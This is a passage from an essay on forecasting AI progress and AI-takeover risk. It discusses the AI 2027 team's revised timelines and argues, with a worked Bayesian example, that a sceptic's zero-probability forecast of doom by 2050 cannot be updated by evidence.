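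The AI 2027 team has changed its dates too. Lifland's median for an AI that can take over AI research was about 2030 before METR's report and 2027 after it. The team also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Anyone can check these forecasts at the end of 2027, even if a takeover never comes. If they fail, people who moved their dates three years earlier largely because of one report should be willing to move them later again.

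Some sceptics have made their forecasts impossible to revise. In Shapira, *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the commentator Prakash Narayanan puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", although he expects recursive self-improvement within a year and incidents much crazier than the Hugging Face attack. He argues that no single AI can take control of the future because AI has many players and somebody has to pay for every data centre. Evidence could count against this argument, for example if one system came to control most of the world's computing power, but odds of zero stay at zero whatever likelihood ratio we multiply them by. If he had started at 1 in 100,000, four independent pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 each would have raised his estimate to about 62 per cent.
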